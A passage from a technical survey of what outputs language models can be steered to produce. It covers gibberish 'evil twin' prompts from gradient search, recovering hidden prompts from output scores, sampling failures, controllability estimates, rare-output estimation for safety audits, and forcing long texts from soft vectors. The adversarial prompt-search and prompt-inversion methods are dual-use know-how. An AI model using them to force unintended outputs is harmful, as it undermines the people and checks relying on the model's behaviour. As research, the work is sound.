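The first logarithm doesn't depend on p, so maximising the probability of the texts minimises the estimate. Melamed and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, starting either from arbitrary tokens or from a prompt that GPT-4 had guessed after reading the texts. Many of the resulting prompts, which they call evil twins, are garbled but work much like the originals. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", for example, the twin begins "Argaacter aerate soil kar két". Its divergence from the original is 3.7, compared with 19.4 for the question "How can I aerate soil in my garden?"

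The results varied widely from prompt to prompt:

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Search from arbitrary tokens | Search from GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| When were atomic weapons first used? | 28.3 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| How can cities become more eco-friendly? | 12.1 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| Explain the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". | 1.2 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

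These divergences cover whole texts, so they cannot be compared with single-token divergences. A divergence of 4 over a 100-token text averages only 0.04 per token.

Across 100 prompts, searching from GPT-4's guess got closer to the target than the guess itself in 92% of cases, and closer than searching from arbitrary tokens in 90%. Searching from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4's guess did without any search. The starting point therefore matters a great deal in hard searches as well as soft ones.

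Every target in this experiment has a perfect solution, the original prompt, so a large divergence suggests that the search failed. For the quotation about the waves, the prompt found from arbitrary tokens is visibly shorter than the original, which may partly explain its divergence of 36.8. Length is a poor explanation for "I started eating healthier", where every variant of the search ended with a divergence of 17.7 or more. Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not always find a close match.

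Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely give different last hidden vectors, so even a good twin is almost certainly not exact. They also recover a prompt exactly from the hidden vectors at all its positions. Still, twins show that prompts with little text in common can have very similar effects.

A prompt can also fit the 100 sampled texts better than it fits the distribution behind them. Melamed and colleagues tested this with soft prompts on Pythia-1.4B, measuring the divergence on 100 texts that the search had not used. The soft prompt came closer to the original as the search used more texts.

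The twins often work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the prompts found on Vicuna-7B to 13 other models and had GPT-4 grade whether the responses answered the original prompts. On Vicuna-7B, 71 of 100 responses got the top grade, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. A top grade means only that the response is a faithful answer, so it doesn't show that the distributions match.

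They did measure the divergence for the Pythia models, which differ in size but have the same training data. On the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the average divergence was 13.3 for prompts found on that model and 18.0 for prompts found on the model with 6.9 billion. On the larger model, it was 19.7 for prompts found on that model and 28.5 for prompts found on the smallest, so a search on a small model is a poor substitute for one on a large model.

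The strange tokens in a twin affect the model's output. Replacing a single token with a marker for unknown text usually changed the output more for a twin than for an ordinary prompt. In the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens changed the output less for twins than for the originals in practically every case, while in Mistral-7B it usually changed the output more for twins.

Researchers once hoped to use garbled prompts in place of handwritten ones. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls this goal somewhat obsolete now that models respond well to plain language. Finding out why prompt searches return gibberish is still useful because it can help predict which reachable outputs people will encounter.

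Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to the loss, which rewards a prompt for making the answer probable but takes no account of how probable the prompt itself is. By Bayes' rule,

P(prompt | answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt).

Suppose a question has a probability of 10⁻¹² as text and gives the answer a probability of 0.3, while a garbled prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and gives the answer 0.9. The usual loss depends only on the answer's probability, which is three times higher with the garbled prompt. Bayes' rule also multiplies by the probability of the prompt itself, which makes the question about 3 × 10²⁷ times more probable than the garbled prompt, given the answer.

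They tested this on 371 pairs of questions and answers with a version of Llama 3.2-1B. Greedy coordinate gradient, started from random tokens, often found prompts that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but these prompts were hardly readable. The researchers then drew prompts from the distribution given by Bayes' rule, using a random walk that replaces, inserts and deletes tokens. These prompts were the most fluent of all, but they made the answer slightly less probable than the real questions did.

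Melamed and colleagues had also tried to make their twins more readable by adding a fluency term to the loss. This gave a worse match than the plain search in 70% of cases. Readability therefore has a drawback in both studies, and a study of what a model can output at all has no reason to accept it.

### Asking for a distribution in plain words

People who want a model to sample from a stated distribution, for instance to simulate survey respondents, usually ask for it in plain words, which works badly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. The model returned A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

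The problem is in the next-token distribution, not in how the program samples from it. For a 70/30 split, the two logits must differ by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Jang and colleagues found differences of up to 16 nats. Dividing all the logits by a temperature above 1 shrinks these gaps, but reducing a gap of 14 nats to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, and the provider allows at most 2.

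The model could nevertheless describe the distributions. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. Averaged over five target distributions, the error was between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, and 0.03 when they asked the model to state the probabilities.

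Some prompt may still produce a 70/30 split despite this failure. The split's entropy is only 0.88 bits, and Wang and colleagues' soft prompts matched even random low-entropy targets almost perfectly, though on a different model.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make both worse. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues trained soft prompts to produce uniform distributions over 100 nouns, proper nouns, verbs or adjectives. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-1B and two small Qwen 2.5 models. The loss was higher for the instruction-tuned version in every pair, and lowest for adjectives in all the models. They don't explain the result for adjectives. The higher loss after instruction tuning may mean that the distributions are harder to produce, or that suitable prompts are harder to find.

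With plain requests, Jang and colleagues found that the error was higher after instruction tuning in three model families. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average error was 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.54 after it. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a model from every stage, it rose from 0.24 before this further training to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44 over the successive stages. More training does not always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that was instead trained on a large amount of additional code had an error of 0.17.

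Changing the weights again can undo some of the damage. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small Qwen 2.5 model to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best method they tried without changing the weights removed only 19% of the error on their test distributions. They then trained the model by drawing a group of answers to each request and rewarding those that were too rare in the group. The probability of heads fell to 4.1%, still about eight times the requested chance. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of 12 models, the worst of four prompt wordings after fine-tuning gave better results than the best wording before it.

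A tuned soft prompt could be an alternative for targets with low entropy, but it requires access to the model's input vectors and a separate search for each target. If the probabilities are already known, a random number generator works better. A language model is useful when the probabilities have to come from the model, as with the opinions of a population. In that case, it is better to ask the model for the probabilities and let a program draw the samples. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues got an average error of 0.22 by asking GPT-4o for the distribution of answers, compared with 0.46 when they had it play 100 respondents one at a time.

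## Experiments that aim at one token or one attribute

A single token is generally easier to produce with a prompt than a whole distribution, at least when the model already assigns that token a fairly high probability. Under greedy decoding, the token only has to be more probable than every other token. An attribute such as formality or length should also be easier to produce than a whole distribution, and it is an even looser requirement than a single token because many different texts share it. The published results for attributes look much worse than those for single tokens, mainly because the attribute experiments were designed to test something different.

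### Making one token the most probable

Bhargava and colleagues measure success over a collection of pairs, each made up of a fixed text x₀ and a target y. They call a model k-ε controllable on the collection if, for a pair drawn at random,

Pr( y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ) ≤ ε.

Rᵏ(x₀) is the set of outputs reachable with prompts of at most k tokens, and ε is the largest share of unreachable targets that the definition allows. If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97 of 100 targets, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03. The same model may do far worse on another collection of pairs, so k and ε mean little without a description of the pairs used.

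The fixed texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Bhargava and colleagues chose the targets in three ways: the token that actually comes next in the article, each of the 75 tokens that the model finds most probable, and tokens drawn evenly from all ranks, from the most to the least probable. With prompts of at most ten tokens, their searches reached these shares of the targets:

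| Target | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| 75 most probable tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Tokens from all ranks | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The results in the first row come from 5,000 openings of 8 to 32 tokens for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40B. Those in the second row come from 25 openings with 75 targets each, or ten openings for Falcon-40B. Ten openings would give 750 pairs, but no whole number of successes out of 750 gives 85.71%, so that figure probably comes from a different number of pairs. The results in the third row come from 616 pairs.

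The actual next token is an easy target, because the opening already leads up to it and models learn to predict this kind of text. The small differences between the models in the first row are weak evidence about the models themselves, because their vocabularies differ in size. Falcon's has 65,536 tokens and Llama's about 30,000, so a ten-token prompt offers 160 bits of choice in Falcon and 149 in Llama. Bhargava and colleagues warn against direct comparisons for this reason.

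The third row is the most informative about the model's limits. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the searches reached, prompt length had little to do with the token's original rank. This can be consistent with the drop from 89% to 46% between the second and third rows, because the 75 most likely tokens are only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary. A sample of 616 tokens from all ranks would contain fewer than one of them on average. Outside that small group, it seems to matter little whether a token's rank is 5,000 or 50,000.

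A target token's original probability also did not reliably predict how long a prompt it needed, although tokens that were already probable enough never needed a long one.

For the first two kinds of target, the logarithm of ε fell roughly linearly as k grew, so each additional prompt token removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether this trend continues beyond ten tokens. The trend is uncertain even within the range they tested, because they switched search methods for prompts longer than three tokens, which may account for part of it.

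### What the failures leave open

In the third row, the searches found prompts for 286 targets and failed on 330. A prompt may exist even when a search fails to find it, so all the percentages in the table are lower bounds on the share of reachable targets, apart from sampling error in the pairs.

The program tried up to seven prompt lengths for each target. With 34 rounds of single-token swaps, a ten-token prompt could change only about three times per position, so a longer run might have reached more targets.

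The known theorems don't settle the matter either. The results of Grivas and colleagues suggest that the output layer is an unlikely cause, and the self-attention control theorem covers only a single attention layer.

What is missing is the miss rate, the share of reachable targets that the search fails to reach. If it were known, one could correct the result:

share reachable = share reached / (1 − miss rate).

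The 46% in the third row would become 58% with a miss rate of 20%, and 77% with a miss rate of 40%. A miss rate of just under 54% would explain all the failures even if every token were reachable.

### Measuring the miss rate with planted solutions

The prompt-recovery tests by Skapars and colleagues measure how often a search misses a prompt that exists, because each test starts from a known prompt. In their main comparison, the searches tried to recover 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens from the output scores of TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The main search methods got similar amounts of computing time.

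Greedy coordinate gradient missed 88.2% of the prompts and PEZ missed 85.9%. The researchers' own method, SODA, missed 20.5%. It gives every position an adjustable mixture of all tokens, optimises the mixtures with the gradient, and regularly checks the prompt made of the highest-scoring tokens. Its miss rate rose steeply with the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen 2.5 (3B) |
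|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 12.8% | 25.9% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 28.6% | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 89.4% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 86.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The number of weights does not explain these differences. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights was easier than Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion, whose vocabulary is three times as large.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of prompt. On TinyStories-33M, SODA missed 20.5% of random prompts, 12.4% of Reddit comments and 4.3% of children's stories, so a rate measured on one kind can be very inaccurate for another.

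These figures can't be inserted directly into the formula for Bhargava and colleagues' experiment, because Skapars and colleagues counted a success only if the search recovered the original prompt exactly. That criterion is reasonable when the target is the full set of scores, since different prompts almost never give identical scores, but it is much too strict for a single target token, which thousands of prompts may rank first. It can also miss successes when the target is a text. Given 25 output tokens without any scores, greedy coordinate gradient failed to recover 98.3% of the original prompts, but some of those runs may have found another prompt that produces the same text.

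A closer test would put a random ten-token prompt before a Wikipedia opening, record which token the model outputs, and then run the search for any prompt that produces that token from the same opening. Random prompts will often produce common tokens, which are easy targets, so the test should keep only cases in which the output was improbable without the prompt. The rate at which the search fails to find a working prompt in these cases would apply much better to the 330 failures.

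Greedy coordinate gradient also seems to depend on luck. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the same method for a different target, searching for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. Runs that began from the same prompt often produced different results. The median gap between the best and worst run was 0.20, where 1 is the highest activation found in a dataset of ordinary text. The swap estimates were also unreliable, with many good replacements ranked too low and many poor ones too high. Starting prompts generated one token after another did better than random ones in 62% of the configurations.

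### Sampling ordinary requests

GenCtrl, a toolkit by Cheng and colleagues, sends a model many ordinary requests, measures an attribute of each answer, and records which values occur. It uses no optimisation and needs neither the weights nor the gradient, so it also works for models that are only available through a provider.

In the main experiment, the attribute is formality. Each dialogue begins with an opening written by another model, Mistral-7B. The program then adds a request for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scores the answer. If the score is wrong, a fixed message states whether the story was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and actual scores. This goes on for up to five turns.

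To estimate the reachable set, Cheng and colleagues divide the range of scores into N intervals, or bins. They ignore any bin that the chosen requests hit with a probability below a threshold p. To find all the other bins with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the number of samples m has to satisfy

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

If each bin has a probability of at least p, a single sample misses a given bin with a probability of at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second expression. The first is needed because m samples can't fill more than m bins.

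For formality, N is 10, and Cheng and colleagues set both δ and p to 0.05. The formula gives log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. With that many, the probability of missing a bin is at most 10 × 0.95¹⁰⁴, or 4.8%. The result holds for any model and any distribution of requests, provided the samples are independent.

The number of samples needed depends far more on the threshold p than on the number of bins. Using ten times as many bins raises it only from 104 to 149. Lowering p to 0.01 with the original number of bins raises it from 104 to 528, and lowering p to one in a million raises it to about 5.3 million.

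Cheng and colleagues get this calculation wrong in an example with eight bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001. They state that 2,204 samples are enough, but the formula gives 5,073. The lower number comes from using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the probability of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%. Their main calculations use the right logarithm.

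The formula was also tested on Gemma3-4B, a Google model, with 10,000 scored answers standing in for the true distribution and the estimate repeated 200 times. The guarantee held with 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough, so the formula overestimated the number needed by a factor of about 2.5 in this case.

### From one opening to all openings

The 104 samples cover a single opening. To find out what a model can reach however the dialogue begins, Cheng and colleagues sample several openings, estimate the reachable set for each and keep only the values that appear in all of them. They want the result to contain the values that at least 90% of openings can reach. The number of openings required is

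log(ε′δ′) / log(1 − α),

where α = 0.1 is the share of openings that may fail, ε′ = 0.05 is the permitted error, and δ′ is the permitted probability of exceeding it.

The estimate for each opening now has to be more reliable, because there are more estimates that could be wrong. One way to reach 95% overall confidence is to use 64 openings with 198 dialogues each, or 12,672 dialogues in total.

The guarantee limits how much the estimate can wrongly include, but not how much it can leave out. Cheng and colleagues write that nothing can be left out, which would be true only if α were zero. Suppose 95% of openings can reach a certain score and the others never do. The score meets the 90% requirement, but the probability that 64 random openings all reach it is only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. The estimated set will therefore usually be smaller than the one they define. Counting the openings that reach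 each score, and keeping the scores that at least 90% of them reach, would avoid this problem.

### What three small models reached

Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B using greedy decoding, with and without five worked examples in the first request. Without examples, all three models fell short of the full range of formality and tended to write too formally. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) report in *Controllable AI* that Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range after five turns. With five examples, it covered the full range.

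The table gives the share of the range that each model covered after five turns with five examples:

| Attribute | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| String length, 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Odd or even number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

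Success on one task does little to predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was perfect on odd and even numbers but covered only 7% of the average word lengths, and on that task it tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". In the main text, Cheng and colleagues describe Gemma3-4B's results on odd and even numbers as strong, but they report in the appendix that its coverage was incomplete.

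The word-length results have the weakest statistical support. The range is eight letters wide and divided into 80 bins of 0.1 letters each. A model that followed every request perfectly would hit each bin with a probability of 1.25%, below the 5% threshold, so the theorem would not guarantee that the samples find any of them. This doesn't explain Qwen3-4B's 7%, because each sampled value counts for everything within 0.1 letters of it, and even 144 samples from a perfect model would cover about 97% of the range for a single opening.

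For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single request with five examples covered more of the formality range than five turns of feedback without examples, but for SmolLM3-3B the feedback covered more. Feedback also made the models overshoot the requested score, even though the message included both that score and the actual one.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, larger models covered more of the formality range. But even the largest, when given no examples, missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random scores.

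Coverage differs from accuracy because a score counts as reached if any request leads to it, even a request for a different score. A model that ignored the requests and wrote stories of random formality would therefore have full coverage. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually produced an odd or even number as requested but did not have full coverage, because the estimate excludes odd or even numbers if there is a single opening from which the model never produces them.

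The estimate also depends on its margin of 0.1. In one dialogue with five examples, Qwen3-4B was asked for a formality of 96.31% and returned stories that scored 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. None matched the requested score, but each was within the margin, so the estimate counts 96.31% as reached.

### Whether a prompt exists and how often prompts work

A few tokens can make the least probable word the most probable, yet five turns of explicit feedback fail to make a model write informally. These results seem to conflict mainly because the researchers chose different sets of prompts and asked different questions about them, though the models and targets also differ.

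Bhargava and colleagues ask whether at least one prompt of up to ten tokens is suitable. Falcon has about 10⁴⁸ such prompts. Cheng and colleagues ask which values the model produces with a probability of at least 5% when requests are drawn from a chosen distribution. In their string-length test, requests differ only in a number from 1 to 10, so with greedy decoding and fixed feedback, each opening allows only ten different dialogues. Running each dialogue once would give an exact answer without statistical estimation.

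Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model write a story with a formality of 0.1. The score is reachable in the first sense. In the second sense, 104 samples would have about a 0.01% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about three million. A GenCtrl estimate would be correct to leave this score out, because the score's probability is far below the threshold.

"Unreachable" in this design therefore means rare under the chosen requests. Cheng and colleagues sometimes claim more, writing that a target outside the estimated set is unreachable with a probability of at least 1 − δ, although their theorem covers only values with a probability of at least p. Amo Alonso and Pavone make a stronger claim, that the missing half of Gemma3-4B's range is provably not reachable by any admissible sequence of interventions. If "admissible" covers only requests without examples, this is still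 too strong, because a request with a probability of 1% could have reached those scores. If it covers all prompts, the experiment with five examples refutes it. Asking the model to repeat a given informal sentence would probably reach those scores too.

The two designs can be combined. Sampling first shows which values ordinary requests produce, and an optimised search can then look for prompts that produce the others. If the search succeeds, the model could produce those values, but the sampled requests failed to elicit them. Sampling alone may be enough for someone building a product, because customers will send ordinary requests. However, both sampling and search give only a lower bound on what the model can output.

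### Outputs too rare for sampling

Some outputs are reachable but very rare, falling between those that appear in 5% of samples and those for which a single prompt exists. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the probability that a given token comes first when the input is drawn from a stated distribution, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A million samples would miss an output with a probability of one in ten million about 90% of the time. If a service answered a billion prompts a day from the same distribution, that output would appear about 100 times a day.

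Importance sampling combines the two designs. It searches for inputs that produce the token and weights each one by its probability under the original distribution. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero, even though the true probability is above zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that estimating the probability this way is therefore at least as hard as finding an input that produces the token. Parulekar and Liu confirm that the method often returns zero for the rarest tokens.

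The alternative is to work with the model's internal vectors. One method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on a set of inputs and splits each final vector into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 1,000 vectors into a million. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they often aren't, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare tokens.

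Parulekar and Liu instead write one very small probability as a product of several larger ones. Their method starts with a collection of typical vectors and keeps, say, the 10% that come closest to making the model rank the token first. It copies these, varies the copies at random while keeping them close to typical vectors, and again keeps the best 10%. If the true probability is one in a million, the token ranks first after six rounds, and the estimate is 0.1⁶. Each round estimates a probability of about 10%, which takes few samples.

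The tests compared both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. Safety auditors might therefore prefer it, since missing a real failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

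Neither method returns a prompt. The vectors they create resemble those that real inputs produce, but there may be no input that produces them. A positive estimate therefore doesn't prove that the token is reachable.

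## Experiments that force long texts out of a few vectors

A single soft vector can make a frozen model reproduce a text of more than a thousand tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a trainable vector in front of a passage. They adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make each token of the passage as probable as possible, given the vector and the correct earlier tokens. Each passage gets its own vector, which is deliberately overfitted to it. The model should then write out the passage when prompted with the vector alone.

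The researchers measured capacity as the longest text for which the model ranked the correct token first more than 99% of the time when given the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing). For passages from old books, capacity was 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, 512 for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M. Llama-3.1-8B also managed 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which it cannot have memorised in training. Eliciting a string therefore doesn't show that a model has seen it, which matters for audits that check whether knowledge has been deleted. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) independently reports the same effect. In its tests, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 passages from a blog and a university website, the longer ones averaging over 200 tokens.

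A model can reproduce longer texts when it is given more vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens with 32 vectors, which together fill its context window of 2,048 positions. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors would be enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens long, but this is uncertain because the growth for Llama-3.2-1B was already slightly less than proportional. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of input–output pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. It also proves that, for vectors of limited size, memorisation has a limit that no prompt length can overcome.

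### Information gain

A token count depends on how predictable the text is. After "once upon a", the model can predict "time" without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measure information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty the vector removes. It equals the text's cross-entropy without the vector minus its cross-entropy with it. Cross-entropy is the loss used earlier for longer texts, here measured in bits.

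Suppose a passage of ordinary prose costs the model 4 bits per token and a string of random words costs 8. A vector that can remove 4,000 bits is then enough for 1,000 tokens of prose or 500 tokens of random words. The token counts differ by a factor of two, but the information gain is the same. The measured values for the Llama models come close to this pattern:

| Model | Books: tokens | Books: bits | Random words: tokens | Random words: bits |
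|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |

Pythia-1.4B is an exception, with 40% more bits for random words than for books. Fan fiction published after the models were trained gave almost the same results as the books, some of which were in Pythia's training data, so training on a text made little difference.

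Each model also has a rough threshold, which is its usual information gain. The search reproduces texts whose cross-entropy is below this threshold. For texts above it, the vector still removes about the same number of bits, but the rest of the uncertainty remains.

Information gain also has a weakness, because it depends on the loss. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Progressive Cramming* by dividing the logits by a constant inside the loss. With a constant of 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,557 tokens at a gain of 2,141 bits. With 0.75, it reproduced 1,509 tokens at a gain of 4,834 bits. Reproduction only requires each token to be the model's most probable choice, whereas information gain also depends on how probable the token is. The gain is therefore steady across kinds of text only when the loss stays the same.

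### The bit budget

An input vector of Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most log₂ 128,256 = 16.97 bits, so 1,568 tokens carry at most about 26,600 bits, or 41% of what the vector stores. At 16.97 bits per token, the whole vector could store 3,862 tokens. A one-token hard prompt has only 128,256 possible values, or about 17 bits, so by the counting argument such prompts can select at most 128,256 texts.

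The 26,600 bits assume that every token is equally likely, which is far from true of a book. Measured by information gain, the vector contributed 4,866 bits, about 7% of its capacity, and the model's own predictions accounted for the rest of the 26,600.

Cramming saves input positions but not storage. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector takes more bits than the plain text it reproduces. A conventional coding method using Pythia-160M's predictions shrinks the same books to about a seventh of their size.

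They also compare models by dividing the number of extra tokens the vector gets right by the theoretical maximum. This share is about 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8% for Pythia-1.4B, and they suggest that a low share could indicate insufficient training. But they used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. Tarasov and colleagues, using a stricter criterion, got 188 tokens from Pythia-1.4B at that rate and 558 at a rate of 1. Much of Pythia's low score may therefore come from how the vector was optimized.

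Kuratov and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.2-3B uses a smaller share of its budget than the 8B model, but they assign both models the same vector size. Sastre and Rosá list only 3,072 numbers per vector for the 3B model. With that size, the share it uses rises from 19% to 25%, close to the larger model's 28%.

### How 99.96% becomes 40%

Under teacher forcing, an error doesn't affect later predictions because the model is always given the correct preceding tokens. In real generation, the model continues from its own mistakes. Tarasov and colleagues compressed 1,568-token passages into vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. Using the same vectors, the model predicted 99.96% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing but 40.44% under greedy decoding.

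An accuracy of 99.96% leaves fewer than one wrong token per passage on average, but a single error can ruin the output. The standard deviation of the greedy score was 48.6 percentage points, almost the highest possible for this average, so most passages must have come out either nearly perfect or almost entirely wrong.

The errors lower greedy accuracy so much because they occur at the start of the passage. In another set of runs, teacher-forced accuracy was 99.1%, or about 15 wrong tokens per passage, but greedy accuracy was 0.4%. The first two tokens were wrong in all 50 passages, probably because they depend almost entirely on the vector, while later tokens can also be predicted from a long stretch of correct text. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss reduced errors on the first token to 28% of passages, but the second was still wrong in 96%.

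Kuratov and colleagues therefore report a teacher-forced capacity of 1,568 tokens. This does not establish that passages of that length are in the reachable set under greedy decoding, which can only be tested by running the model without the correct text.

### Growing the text one token at a time

Progressive cramming, the method of Tarasov and colleagues, avoids leftover errors by adding tokens one at a time. It adjusts the vector until the model ranks the passage's first token first, then adds the second token and continues from the current vector until both are right. It stops when a new token takes more than 1,000 steps or the whole passage takes more than 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens without a teacher-forced error. Tokens to which the model assigned lower probability tended to take more steps, with rank correlations between surprisal and step count of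 0.44 to 0.59 in four models.

Greedy decoding should reproduce the whole passage if the model ranks each correct token first given the correct tokens before it. *Progressive Cramming* reports 100% greedy accuracy in its main comparison, but in a test described in an appendix, the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only 68.5% of the text with ordinary generation software. The search for vectors stops as soon as the correct token's logit is even slightly higher than the runner-up's. Generation processes a shorter sequence at each step than the search did, so the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the logits. When two logits are nearly tied, this is enough to put the wrong token first.

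Tarasov and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, decoding with the same fixed-length computation as in the search, restored most of the lost tokens. The second was to require a margin between the right token and the runner-up during the search. With a margin of 1 and extra weight on the weakest tokens, greedy accuracy reached 100% with ordinary software, but the average length fell to 700 tokens. The figure of 1,438 tokens thus holds for a decoder that repeats the search's arithmetic exactly.

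### Depth, width and the search

All these capacities are lower bounds, and some are loose. Tarasov and colleagues also wrote the vector as Wz + b and had the search adjust the matrix W, the short vector z and the vector b together. This cannot make any new output reachable, because b alone can already be any vector. But the average for SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 335 tokens to 957, so the earlier limit came from the search method.

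This matters for their experiment on model size. They cut models down to their first few layers, retrained each one briefly to repair the damage, and ran progressive cramming again. The table gives the average number of tokens reproduced:

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
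| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |

Capacity generally grows with depth and with width, the number of entries in each vector. Three SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers, with widths of 576, 960 and 2,048, had capacities of 42, 85 and 429 tokens, respectively.

Neither trend is monotonic in Tarasov and colleagues' table, although they describe both that way. SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers than with all 24, and with two or four layers it beat the much larger Qwen3-8B. The full SmolLM2 model may have done worse than the eight-layer version because of the search, since it reached 957 tokens with the other parameterisation, or because only the shortened models received extra training.

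Prefix-tuning, which can also create states that no input produces, raises the capacity further. With it, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 8,192 tokens under teacher forcing. The next length tried, 16,384 tokens, exceeded the available memory.

### Hundreds of tokens in a single pass

The model does not even have to generate the text step by step. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, filled the whole input with copies of two trained vectors, e and m, in the order

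e, m, m, …, m.

The model ran once and output one token at each position. With at least 99% accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words. This method often had about half the capacity of step-by-step generation, but it was 279 times as fast on average.

When one vector was repeated throughout the input, the model predicted only 45% of the tokens correctly, even in two-token texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets leave the roles of the two vectors open, but the structure of attention explains why one is not enough. If all inputs are identical, their value vectors are too, and every weighted average that attention forms from them is that same vector. Llama encodes position only in the queries and keys, which change the weights but not the values. Every position therefore gives the same next-token distribution, and the model can only repeat a single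 token. If a different vector comes first, the share of attention it receives can vary by position, which allows the output to vary too.

The second vector, m, can be shared across texts. When 256 texts shared one m, the best of ten random starts still gave nearly perfect accuracy, though the average start reached only 83%.

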